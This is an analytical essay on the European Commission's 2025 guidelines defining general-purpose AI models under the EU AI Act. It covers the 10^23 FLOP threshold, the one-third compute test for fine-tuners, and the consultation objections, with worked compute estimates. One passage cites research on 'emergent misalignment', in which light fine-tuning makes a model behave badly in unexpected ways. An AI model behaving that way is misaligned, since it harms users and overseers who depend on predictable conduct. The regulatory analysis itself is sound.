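# Disputes over compute thresholds in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models

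## The AI Act's rules, the 2025 consultation and how training compute is measured

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. Chapter V regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and image generators, which many other companies build into their own products. Its rules have applied since 2 August 2025. Shortly before that date, the European Commission, which enforces the rules, had to decide which models they cover and when a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on duties of its own. It based both tests mainly on the amount of computation used in training. Companies, researchers and trade groups objected to a first version of the tests in spring 2025. In July the Commission changed both tests but kept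 computation as the measure.

### Duties and definitions

The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name, for money or for free. This includes companies outside the EU, which must usually appoint a representative inside it. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, and show this technical documentation on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these rules. It must also give separate documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its inner workings public are exempt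 from both documentation duties, but must still have the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

Providers of models with systemic risk, the most capable class, must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

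A large AI company knows that these rules apply to it, but a small company with a modest model of its own may not know whether they do. That depends on Article 3(63), which defines a model as general-purpose if it displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The article doesn't say how to measure these criteria, including how many tasks make a wide range or whether translating from Polish is a different task from translating from French. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't meet the definition and the model behind a leading chatbot does, but many small language models are harder to classify because they can translate, summarise and write emails, all somewhat badly.

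In *EU Commission seeks stakeholder contributions to shape guidelines on GPAI models*, the law firm Hogan Lovells wrote of "a range of interpretative challenges" for providers. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, pointed out that the Act sets a computation figure for systemic risk but none for what makes a model general-purpose or for when a modified model counts as one. The Commission published its final text, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (the "July guidelines" from here on), on 18 July 2025. In it, the Commission conceded that the definition lists factors in a general manner and sets no specific criteria that a provider could use to check its own model.

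Recital 98 comes closest to giving a number. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before an EU law's articles, and they guide interpretation but impose no duties. In recital 98, the legislators wrote that models "with at least a billion of parameters" and trained on "a large amount of data" should count as general and capable enough. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that are set during training. The AI Office pointed out in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (the "April draft"), the working document of 22 April 2025 that opened the dispute, that the recital gives a figure for the size of the model but none for the data.

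The missing figure matters a lot in practice. One of the example models in the April draft has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). One in the July guidelines has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

### What a FLOP count measures

The AI Office wanted a test that a small company could apply to itself. It thought it impossible to list the qualifying tasks, and it judged benchmarks, the standard exams for AI models, too immature to base a legal classification on. It settled on training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS, for a chip's speed in operations per second.

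For an ordinary language model, a developer can estimate the total from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model makes a prediction, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token, and it leaves out some smaller amounts of compute, such as the extra arithmetic that very long inputs require.

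The AI Office's own example shows the sum. A model with 1.1 billion parameters that trains on 3 trillion tokens needs

6 × (1.1 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) = 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP,

or about 2 × 10^22. The AI Office checked this against the hours that the developers' chips had run, and got 2.1 × 10^22. On a single chip of the type in that example, an Nvidia A100 at a little over half its peak speed, the job would take about four years. At the same speed one chip would get through 10^22 FLOP in about two years and 10^23 in about nineteen, and would need almost 1,900 years for 10^25. (Developers use many chips at once, which is why training runs finish at all.)

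Because the formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, doubling either one doubles the total. The 1.1-billion-parameter model would have used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP if it had trained on only 300 billion tokens. On 36 trillion tokens, it would have used about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than a hundred times as much. Both versions would have the billion parameters that recital 98 mentions.

Setting a threshold in FLOP therefore also determines what counts as "a large amount of data", for which the recital gives no figure. For a model with one billion parameters, a threshold of 10^22 FLOP corresponds to about 1.7 trillion tokens of training data, and 10^23 FLOP to about 17 trillion.

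### The consultation

The AI Office published the April draft with an online questionnaire and accepted answers until noon on 22 May 2025. The launch notice, the European Commission's *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025), invited responses from model providers, companies that build on their models, civil society, academics, other experts and public authorities.

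The AI Office first asked whether respondents agreed that training compute is "currently the best metric" for generality and capabilities, "despite its various shortcomings". It then asked whether 10^22 FLOP is a reasonable threshold and how many models and organisations it would bring into scope. Later questions, about companies that modify models, asked for examples of modifications that exceed the proposed threshold for becoming a provider but should not make the company one, and of modifications below the systemic-risk threshold that still change that risk.

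Someone who thinks compute is a poor measure can still answer yes to the first question if they know of nothing better, so a yes is weak support for using compute. Showing only that compute is flawed does not really answer the question either, since the AI Office acknowledged this when it asked, calling compute "an imperfect proxy" in the draft.

Much of what outsiders know about the questionnaire comes from the *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025) by FIZ Karlsruhe, a German non-profit institute for scientific information. The statement reproduces most of the questions alongside the institute's answers. FIZ Karlsruhe answered no to the first two questions and also to the question of whether compute is the best way to measure a modification.

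Microsoft took a milder position in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* (2025). It considered direct tests of capability the best metric, but accepted compute for the near term and asked for a capability-based alternative alongside it. The paper quotes and answers the consultation's first question. The public copy is the one Microsoft's German subsidiary sent to the economics ministry in Berlin on 23 June 2025, a month after the consultation closed, according to the company's entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). It is unclear whether Microsoft also sent a version to the Commission.

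The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, announced its response a day before the deadline. BSA (2025) complained that a "rigid" threshold creates legal uncertainty and risks misidentifying which companies the law covers. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, linked to its submission in a notice about the final text, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

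The Commission does not appear to have published a summary of the responses. Its page for the final text, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), offers the guidelines in 24 languages and the decision approving them, but no information on who responded or what they said. The only public responses are those that respondents released themselves. This sample is skewed, probably towards organisations that had complaints and press offices, and it does not show how many respondents supported using compute.

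Specific changes are also hard to trace to specific objections. The European Commission wrote that it had taken into account the consultation and advice from a pool of experts at its Joint Research Centre, and that it had shown an earlier version to the member states on 30 June. When it explained the higher general threshold, it referred to its choice of example models and named no respondent.

### The two tests in April and in July

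The first test determines whether a model is general-purpose. The second concerns downstream modifiers, meaning anyone other than the original provider who changes a model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). The Commission changed the figures in both tests between April and July.

| | April draft (22 April 2025) | July guidelines (18 July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| A model counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
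| and it can generate | text and/or images | language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text |
| A modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than | about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the general threshold | a third of the original model's own training compute |
| For a modifier to become a provider of a model with systemic risk | about 3 × 10^24 FLOP on a model already in that class, or more than 10^25 FLOP for original and modification together | a third of the original's training compute, on a model already in that class |
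| If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original's compute | no general substitute needed, since the one-third lines are fixed | a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 if the original has systemic risk |
| Form of the test | rebuttable presumption | indicative criterion |

The last row shows a difference in legal form. Under the April draft's rebuttable presumption, a model above the threshold was in scope and a model below it was out of scope, unless evidence showed otherwise. An indicative criterion suggests how the Commission will classify a model, but the Commission still assesses each case individually. This approach also allows exceptions in both directions. The Commission gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech, which is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP. A model below 10^23 FLOP can be general-purpose if it is unusually general and capable.

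### Legal standing, enforcement and later changes

The July guidelines do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a company can argue that the Commission has misread Article 3(63). But the Commission alone enforces Chapter V, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The thresholds also differ in legal status. The 10^25 figure for systemic risk is in the Act itself, and the Commission can change it only through a formal legal instrument called a delegated act. The 10^23 figure and the one-third test are only in the guidelines, which the Commission can amend or withdraw on its own. It has committed to reviewing the guidelines in light of providers' experience, technical change, its own enforcement and the Court's rulings.

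The Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also demand information and order a provider to reduce a risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

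The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked for themselves whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk.

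Those criteria appear to be unchanged as of December 2026. According to Philip Haynes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, the EU's first major revision of the Act, delayed some deadlines, lightened duties for smaller organisations and extended the Act's bans to AI-made child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Neither Haynes nor the European Commission's *AI Act* overview mentions a change to either compute test, and the July 2025 guidelines still seem to be the current version.

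## Whether 10^23 FLOP marks out a general-purpose model

### The Commission's argument

The Commission chose compute because it saw no way to list the qualifying tasks and wanted a test that small companies could apply themselves. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. The Commission did not repeat the AI Office's April assessment of benchmarks when it explained the July test, and it said in a footnote that it may consider benchmarks in the future.

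Most of these points are good reasons to want a number that is easy to estimate, but they would support a plain parameter count almost as well. The link between compute and generality comes from recital 98, in which the legislators declared that models with a billion parameters and a large amount of data "should be considered" general. The Commission estimated how much compute it takes to train such a model, but it did not show that models above the threshold can do more kinds of task than models below it. The annexes to both versions give parameters, tokens or chip hours for the example models, but not what the models can do.

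Using 10^23 FLOP to identify general-purpose models is defensible as a reading of the law. As a claim about AI models, it relies on the fact that, among models of similar design and age, those with more training compute are usually better at most things. This tendency is little help in judging a model built for one job or in comparing models built several years apart.

### Objections from industry and rights holders

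Opposition to compute thresholds began before the consultation. While the Act was still under negotiation, Google (2023) called thresholds for compute, training data or number of users "unsuitable" in a position paper.

BSA, the software trade group, called the April threshold "arbitrary" and complained that it would keep shifting. It pointed to the AI Office's own admission that the approach would need updating, and argued that this would make it hard for companies, especially smaller ones, to plan investments. Less than two months after BSA's statement, the threshold rose tenfold, from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. A company that had kept its model under 10^22 FLOP was still below the threshold in July, and one that had gone slightly over was now well below it. A rising threshold mainly hurts companies that have already spent money on compliance that turns out to be unnecessary.

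BSA suggested replacing the number with a qualitative test, such as whether a model's core capabilities pose the significant risk that the Act covers. This doesn't fit the definition very well, because Article 3(63) is about the range of tasks a model can perform and doesn't mention risk. Risk becomes a criterion at the higher tier, for models with systemic risk, and the basic duties, such as having a copyright policy, don't depend on a model being dangerous. A qualitative test would also bring back some of the uncertainty BSA complained about, since "core capabilities" are no easier to check than "significant generality".

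The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and brokers, rejected compute as the sole measure but accepted a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. AFME's *Consultation Response* (2025) describes the figure as high enough for now, but the association had doubts about the future because hardware and software are developing quickly. Faster chips make each FLOP cheaper, so more companies will be able to afford 10^23 of them, but a given training run still takes the same number. Better training methods are the bigger problem for the threshold, because they let a developer get a more capable model from the same compute.

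AFME wanted the Commission to consider a model's range of tasks and how many types of input it accepts, such as text, images and video, as well as compute. The July guidelines come fairly close to this, though not necessarily because of AFME. They combine compute with types of output, and a model's range of tasks can override both. AFME also asked that models for regulated, well-defined purposes such as credit assessment not count as general-purpose on compute alone. A model that can only assess credit would fall outside the July definition.

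Rights holders made a similar objection for the opposite reason. In a joint letter on the April draft, the Brussels coalition Creativity Works! wrote that compute alone should not decide whether the Act applies to a model, according to CEPIC, which co-signed it. The coalition also asked the Commission to consider video and audio alongside text and images. While BSA worried that the threshold would wrongly catch some companies, photographers, musicians and publishers have more to fear from models being left out, because only providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Respondents who objected to compute as the only criterion may therefore have wanted either a narrower or a wider scope.

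### Benchmarks, risk tests and a graded zone

FIZ Karlsruhe proposed three alternatives and preferred a risk test, in which providers would assess whether their model could cause the harms the Act is meant to prevent. The institute compared counting FLOP to regulating a plastic product by how long the manufacturer kept the plastic warm, rather than by whether the product has sharp edges. The comparison suits dangerous products, but the Act's basic duties also apply to harmless models, so this proposal has the same problem as BSA's. Providers would also have to predict how other companies will use their models, and the Act's rules on particular uses already cover much of that.

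FIZ Karlsruhe next proposed setting minimum scores on industry benchmarks. It argued that these tests are evidently good enough for developers, who advertise their scores when they release a model. It added that running the tests costs very little compared with training, and that developers have hardly any reason to score badly on purpose, since a low score makes a model less attractive. This last point applies mainly to companies that compete on general ability. A company that sells a model for summarising contracts loses nothing from a poor chemistry score, and may welcome one that keeps the model out of scope. Someone would also have to choose the benchmarks and the passing scores, which is close to drawing up the list of tasks that the AI Office thought impossible.

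Microsoft preferred capability tests in principle, but warned in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* that relying fully on benchmarks would not yet give legal certainty, because models quickly reach top scores, new benchmarks keep replacing old ones, and there is no standard approach. It also thought the obvious quantitative alternatives were worse than compute, because the quality of training data matters more than its volume, and the amount of money invested is even further removed from what a model can do.

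If the capability-based test that Microsoft asked for as an alternative were optional, it could only reduce the number of models covered. Providers above the threshold would take the test in the hope of having their models excluded, but a provider below the threshold with an unusually capable model would have no reason to take it.

The AI Office's use of benchmarks in April was a little awkward. One of its examples was a model trained only on speech, which fell outside the presumption because it generated neither text nor images. The AI Office still classified it as general-purpose, on the grounds that benchmarks showed it could do about as much as a text model. FIZ Karlsruhe pointed out a related problem, which was that the AI Office exempted models with a narrow use although it had said that nobody could list the relevant tasks. These positions are not quite contradictory, since one can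 recognise that transcribing speech is a single task without a complete list of tasks. Models in between, such as one that only writes code, are harder to classify.

If the Commission kept compute as a criterion, FIZ Karlsruhe wanted it to set two thresholds. Models below a very low threshold would never count as general-purpose, and models above a higher one always would. For models in between, the Commission would weigh other factors, such as those in Annex XIII, the Act's list of criteria for systemic risk. The lower threshold would help small developers, who currently have no figure below which they are certainly out of scope. The upper threshold would not work, because a speech transcriber could exceed almost any figure and still do only one thing, and the Commission cannot use guidelines to classify a model as general-purpose if it does not meet the Act's definition.

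FIZ Karlsruhe also gave an example of a capable model that might slip under the April threshold, but it does not hold up. It chose OpenAI's o4-mini, which it said was thought to have around 8 billion parameters, and calculated that such a model would need at least 4 × 10^11 training tokens to reach 10^22 FLOP. By the usual formula the answer is about half that, or 210 billion tokens. The size is unconfirmed, and even if it is right, 210 billion tokens is very little by current standards. With 15 trillion tokens, a model of that size would use

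6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is over the July threshold as well as the April one. Even 3.3 trillion tokens, the lowest count that the Commission gives for any model in the July annex, would bring it to about 1.6 × 10^23.

A better argument in the same statement is that some techniques improve a model's answers without further training. A developer can have a program look up relevant documents and add them to the user's question, or include a few worked examples. A small model may then match a larger one with no change in its training compute. But any test of the model alone, such as a benchmark run without the documents, would also have trouble capturing this improvement.

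### Why the threshold rose tenfold

The Commission based both thresholds on unnamed example models with roughly a billion parameters. It used four in April and eight in July, and only two appear in both annexes.

| Example model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Annex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1 billion | not given | 3 × 10^21 | April |
| Language | 1.1 billion | 3 trillion | 2 × 10^22 | April |
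| Language | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | both |
| Image | 1 billion | not given | 1.2 × 10^23 (April), 10^23 (July) | both |
| Language | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | July |
| Language | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 | July |
| Language | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | July |
| Language | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 | July |
| Language | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | July |
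| Language | 1 billion | not given | 6.5 × 10^23 | July |

The European Commission dropped the two models trained with the least compute. It explained in a footnote that non-commercial actors, such as academic groups, had trained them purely for research, so they were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. Dropping them is almost enough to produce the new threshold of 10^23 FLOP. It raises the geometric mean (the natural average for figures that differ by multiples) from about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP for all four April models to about 9.5 × 10^22 for the remaining two.

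The footnote's reason is not very good. A model can perform the same tasks regardless of who trained it, and the Act also applies to providers who give their models away. A better defence would be that research groups cannot afford as much data as companies use. This fits the smaller of the two models, which by the usual formula would have trained on about 500 billion tokens. It does not fit the other, which trained on 3 trillion, almost as many as the 3.8-billion-parameter model that the Commission kept. At 1.1 billion parameters, it was also much closer to the billion in recital 98.

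The figure of 10^23 is better supported than the footnote. The July annex gives token counts for six language models, with a median of 15 trillion. Training a model with exactly one billion parameters on that many tokens would take 9 × 10^22 FLOP. Including the two research models lowers this only to about 6.6 × 10^22. So if "a large amount of data" means what developers typically used in 2025, the result is much closer to 10^23 than to 10^22.

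The threshold matches recital 98 less closely for individual models. The 3.8-billion-parameter model has almost four times the recital's one billion parameters but stays under the threshold, so the Commission in effect treats 3.3 trillion tokens as slightly less than a large amount of data. The 600-million-parameter model is over the threshold despite having fewer than a billion parameters. The legislators did not say that smaller models can't be general, but the recital doesn't support including them either.

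Two more of the examples are odd. The model with 2.6 billion parameters reached its 10 trillion tokens by training on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. A single pass would have taken about 10^21 FLOP, below even the April threshold, so high training compute does not always mean a large dataset. The other model, with one billion parameters, would need about 108 trillion tokens to use 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, three times as many as any other model in the annex. The Commission estimated that total from chip hours, and the estimate is probably too high or includes work other than ordinary training.

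A bigger difficulty is that typical amounts of data keep growing. The Commission calls 10^23 FLOP typical "as of the time of writing". If it keeps matching the threshold to current practice, it will have to raise it again, and a model that was general-purpose in 2025 could then drop below the threshold without losing any capabilities. Better training methods would be a reason to lower the threshold, since developers could make equally capable models with less compute. The Commission has not said which of these trends it would follow. BSA's complaint about instability is stronger here than it was against the July increase.

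### Types of output and exceptions

The July criterion combines a compute threshold with a list of output types, and the Commission changed both. It now counts speech as well as text because, it argued, language in either form lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. The Commission acknowledged that image and video models usually have a narrower range, but included them because they can produce flexible content for many different tasks. This gave Creativity Works! part of what it had asked for, since the criterion now covers video and speech but not other audio.

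Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* points out that the range of tasks a model can perform is still "paramount" and can override the criterion in either direction. The Commission's examples illustrate only one direction. Six of its nine examples of out-of-scope models meet the criterion by its own account, and are excluded only because they do one narrow task, such as transcribing speech or reading text aloud. All six used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. The Commission gives no example of a general-purpose model below 10^23 FLOP, so a company with a small but versatile model has little guidance. The threshold mainly separates large language models from small ones. For specialised models, someone still has to judge how many tasks the model can perform, a judgement the Commission wanted to spare companies.

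Two of the six models, one that sharpens images and one that repairs them, do not even meet the criterion as written. The Commission reasons that they can generate images, but the July criterion requires that a model generate images from text. The reasoning seems to date from April, when any image output was enough.

The Commission gave the example of a model that generates music, including lyrics, from text prompts. The model meets the criterion because singing lyrics counts as generating speech, but it isn't general-purpose if it can only generate music. The Commission did not explain why producing many kinds of picture counts as a wide range of tasks but producing many kinds of music does not. A music generator can supply film scores, advertising jingles and dance tracks, which seem about as distinct as a logo and a landscape.

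The threshold matters to the music industry because a provider whose model falls outside the definition of general-purpose has no duty under Article 53 to publish a summary of the songs it trained on. Music Business Worldwide's *The EU AI Act's rules on AI content labeling and training* names the music generators Suno and Udio in its explanation of who is a provider under the Act's labelling rules, which apply to generative systems whether or not the underlying model is general-purpose. In IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), forty rights holders' organisations rejected the final guidelines and two related documents. They complained that the Commission had largely ignored their feedback on copyright, but did not mention the compute threshold.

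The official position on code changed without explanation. In April the AI Office used a model trained only on code with 10^23 FLOP as an example, suggesting that its provider could rebut the presumption because coding is a narrow set of tasks. In July the Commission dropped the example and stated in a footnote that text includes code. A code model above 10^23 FLOP therefore meets the criterion, and its provider can no longer cite an official example when claiming an exception. The July position seems better. A model that can program can build a website, analyse a company's accounts or control a machine, and that range of tasks seems no narrower than generating pictures.

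### Protein models

ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, raises the question of whether a model can be general within a single field. It works with a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function, and can fill in missing parts of each. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model*, concluded that the July guidelines exclude it but argued that the Act should cover it. They worry about biological weapons. In an assessment they call subjective, they judged that the model could make four of the seven steps towards an attack easier. Other researchers they cite doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world risk. Only a general-purpose model can be classed as having systemic risk, so the provider of a specialised model has no duty under these rules to assess such dangers, however serious they are.

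The Act itself could be read to cover ESM3. Even the smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, which is above the threshold in recital 98, and it can perform several distinct tasks, such as predicting a protein's structure and labelling its function. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences. But the legislators did not say whether a wide range of tasks within biology is enough to make a model general-purpose, and the July guidelines suggest that it isn't. ESM3 does not generate human language, and the Commission lists models of "physical systems" among its examples of models out of scope.

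Qureshi and colleagues treat the language requirement as the obstacle, because they believe that even the smallest version exceeds 10^23 FLOP. They put its training compute at 1.07 × 10^24, which does not fit their other figures. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the usual formula gives

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

This is about a fifteenth of the July threshold and is also below the April one. The higher figure is probably for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The difference matters because anyone can download the smallest version, which is why the paper studies it. The developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the larger versions only through its own service, with safety filters.

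Removing the language requirement from the guidelines, one of the paper's proposed remedies, would therefore not be enough for the downloadable version to meet the criterion. The Commission could still classify it as general-purpose under the exception for models that don't meet the criterion, and then designate it as having systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy, preferably combined with a revision of the guidelines. But designation would stretch the word "general-purpose" to cover a protein model that can do nothing outside biology. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose, though that would take much longer.

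## When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

### The gap in the Act

A Commission spokesperson pointed out in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that many European businesses modify an existing model instead of developing their own. A bank, for example, might fine-tune a downloaded language model on its own documents. The result is usually still a general-purpose model, so someone may have to document it, but the Act does not make clear whether the bank is responsible for doing so.

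Recital 97 says that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but not when this happens or when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. Recital 109 adds that a provider's duties after a modification should cover only that modification, which suggests that modifiers have some duties. Article 25 does set out when a company that substantially modifies somebody else's AI becomes its provider, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as a finished tool for sorting job applications, and not for the models inside them.

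In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), Hacker and Holweg consider reading the Act as placing no duties on modifiers. They reject this reading mainly because a company could then fine-tune a highly capable model on hate speech without anyone having to assess the result, since the company would not be a provider and the original provider would not have done the fine-tuning. They accept that only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

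The Commission's July guidelines also set out the principle that a modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses. The Commission took the idea from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes meant to alter its performance, purpose or type. The analogy supports the principle better than it supports a compute test. The Blue Guide's test depends on what a change does to a product, whereas compute measures how much work went into the change, and a change that takes little work, such as removing the guard from a power saw, can still make a product much more dangerous.

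### A fixed threshold in April, a relative one in July

In April the AI Office proposed presuming that anyone who modifies a model is a provider if the modification used more than "a third of the training compute threshold for the original model". That threshold was 10^22 FLOP, so the cutoff was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for every model. In July the Commission replaced this cutoff with a third of the compute used to train the original model.

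The April and July wordings are easy to confuse. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, wrongly describes the April test as a third of the original model's compute and treats the July test as unchanged. Hacker and Holweg make the same mistake about the April test.

The difference is large. A model with 70 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens used

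6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Fine-tuning the model takes about 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A modifier would have crossed the April threshold after about 8 billion tokens, but crosses the July threshold only after 5 trillion. At the chip speed in the AI Office's April example, training on 8 billion tokens would take about 5,500 chip-hours, or less than a day on 256 chips. Training on 5 trillion would take the same chips about a year and a half.

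The table shows the amount of fine-tuning data at which a modifier becomes a provider for this model and two others. The largest model counts as having systemic risk because its training used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Original model | April draft | July guidelines | July, if the original's compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens | 370 billion tokens | 6 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
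| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 8 billion | 5 trillion | 79 billion |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1.4 billion for the basic duties, 1.4 trillion for the systemic-risk duties | 5 trillion for all duties | 1.4 trillion for all duties |

The European Commission explained the change as a matter of equal treatment. Since compute grows with the number of parameters, fine-tuning on a given dataset takes more of it on a large model than on a small one. Under the fixed line, someone modifying the 1.5-billion-parameter model could have used almost fifty times as much data as someone modifying the 70-billion-parameter one. Under the relative test, the number of parameters cancels out. If P is the number of parameters, D the original training tokens and M the fine-tuning tokens, the test is

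6 × P × M > ⅓ × 6 × P × D, or simply M > D / 3.

For ordinary fine-tuning, then, the modifier becomes a provider by using more than a third as many tokens as the original provider did.

The Commission's argument does not fully justify this result. If the aim is to treat the same fine-tuning job equally on every model, the threshold should depend only on the number of parameters, but the July threshold also depends on how much data the original provider used. One of the Commission's example models has 2.5 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, while another has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion. Adding 5 trillion tokens would make someone a provider if they started from the first model but not the second. There may be a good reason for this, since new data probably changes a model less when it has already trained on a great deal, but the Commission did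 not give it. The Commission also did not explain in either version why it chose a third rather than a tenth or a half.

### When the original's compute is unknown

A relative test requires the modifier to know how much compute the original provider used. If the modifier cannot be expected to know this and cannot estimate it, the July guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk.

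For the 70-billion-parameter model, this lowers the cutoff from 5 trillion tokens to about 79 billion. If the original model meets the relevant threshold, the substitute is never higher than the real figure, because a third of the model's compute is at least a third of the threshold. Missing information therefore disadvantages the modifier, although the original provider has usually withheld it.

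AFME had complained in May that many providers do not disclose their compute, and that modifiers have to rely on what those providers tell them. This was only partly a problem under the April draft, because its one-third thresholds were fixed amounts of compute. The Commission then made the threshold relative to the original model's compute, so that figure became relevant to every modifier. The Act's disclosure rules don't help modifiers much. Microsoft noted in its consultation paper that providers were expected to report their compute to the AI Office and national authorities, but not to downstream companies.

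FIZ Karlsruhe suggested that, if compute remained the measure, developers of open-source models should publish the compute figure, which they already have, so that others can check whether a model is regulated. The July guidelines do not require this.

The substitute threshold should affect few companies. Developers of downloadable models often publish the number of parameters and sometimes the number of training tokens, which is enough to estimate the training compute. Developers of closed models publish less, but their customers often fine-tune the models through the developer's own service. The European Commission wrote in a footnote that control over the model's weights, the numbers that fine-tuning changes, may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model. A bank that fine-tunes a closed model this way may therefore not count as a downstream modifier.

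### Whether compute tracks significant change

BSA argued that a company that adjusts a model to filter emails, for example, should not have the same duties as the developer of a large model. To cross the April threshold with the 70-billion-parameter model, the company would have needed to train it on about 27 million emails of 300 tokens each. It would now need about 17 billion. If the finished model could only filter emails, it would not be a general-purpose model, and the company would have no duties under these rules.

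AFME wanted a fine-tuner to become a provider only if the fine-tuning significantly expands the range of tasks a model can perform or the types of input and output it supports. The Commission's wider principle is probably right, because fine-tuning can make a model much better or more dangerous at something it could already do. AFME agreed that compute is the best available measure of a modification, even though it had rejected compute as the sole measure of generality.

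FIZ Karlsruhe worried instead that fine-tuning a model for something like disinformation could change its systemic risk while using much less compute than the April line. It knew of no modification above the line that deserved an exemption. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which even a little fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in unexpected ways. The AI Office had assumed in April that no existing downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk, but gave no evidence for this.

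DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a good example of a cheap modification with a large effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025 along with R1, its much larger reasoning model. It started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model by Alibaba, and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples that R1 had written. *The EU Is Trying to Regulate AI*, a blog post about the April draft, gives a rough estimate of the compute, made with help from ChatGPT:

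| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the original model | 1.62 × 10^23 |
| Generating the examples with R1 | 5.9 × 10^19 |
| Fine-tuning the small model on them, twice over | 1.4 × 10^19 |

The modification used about one seven-hundredth of the compute that the July test requires, even counting the compute used to generate the examples. The estimate implies an average of 1,000 tokens per example, which is probably too low for R1's long chains of reasoning. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, the modification would still have used less than a seventieth of the July threshold and less than a quarter of the April one.

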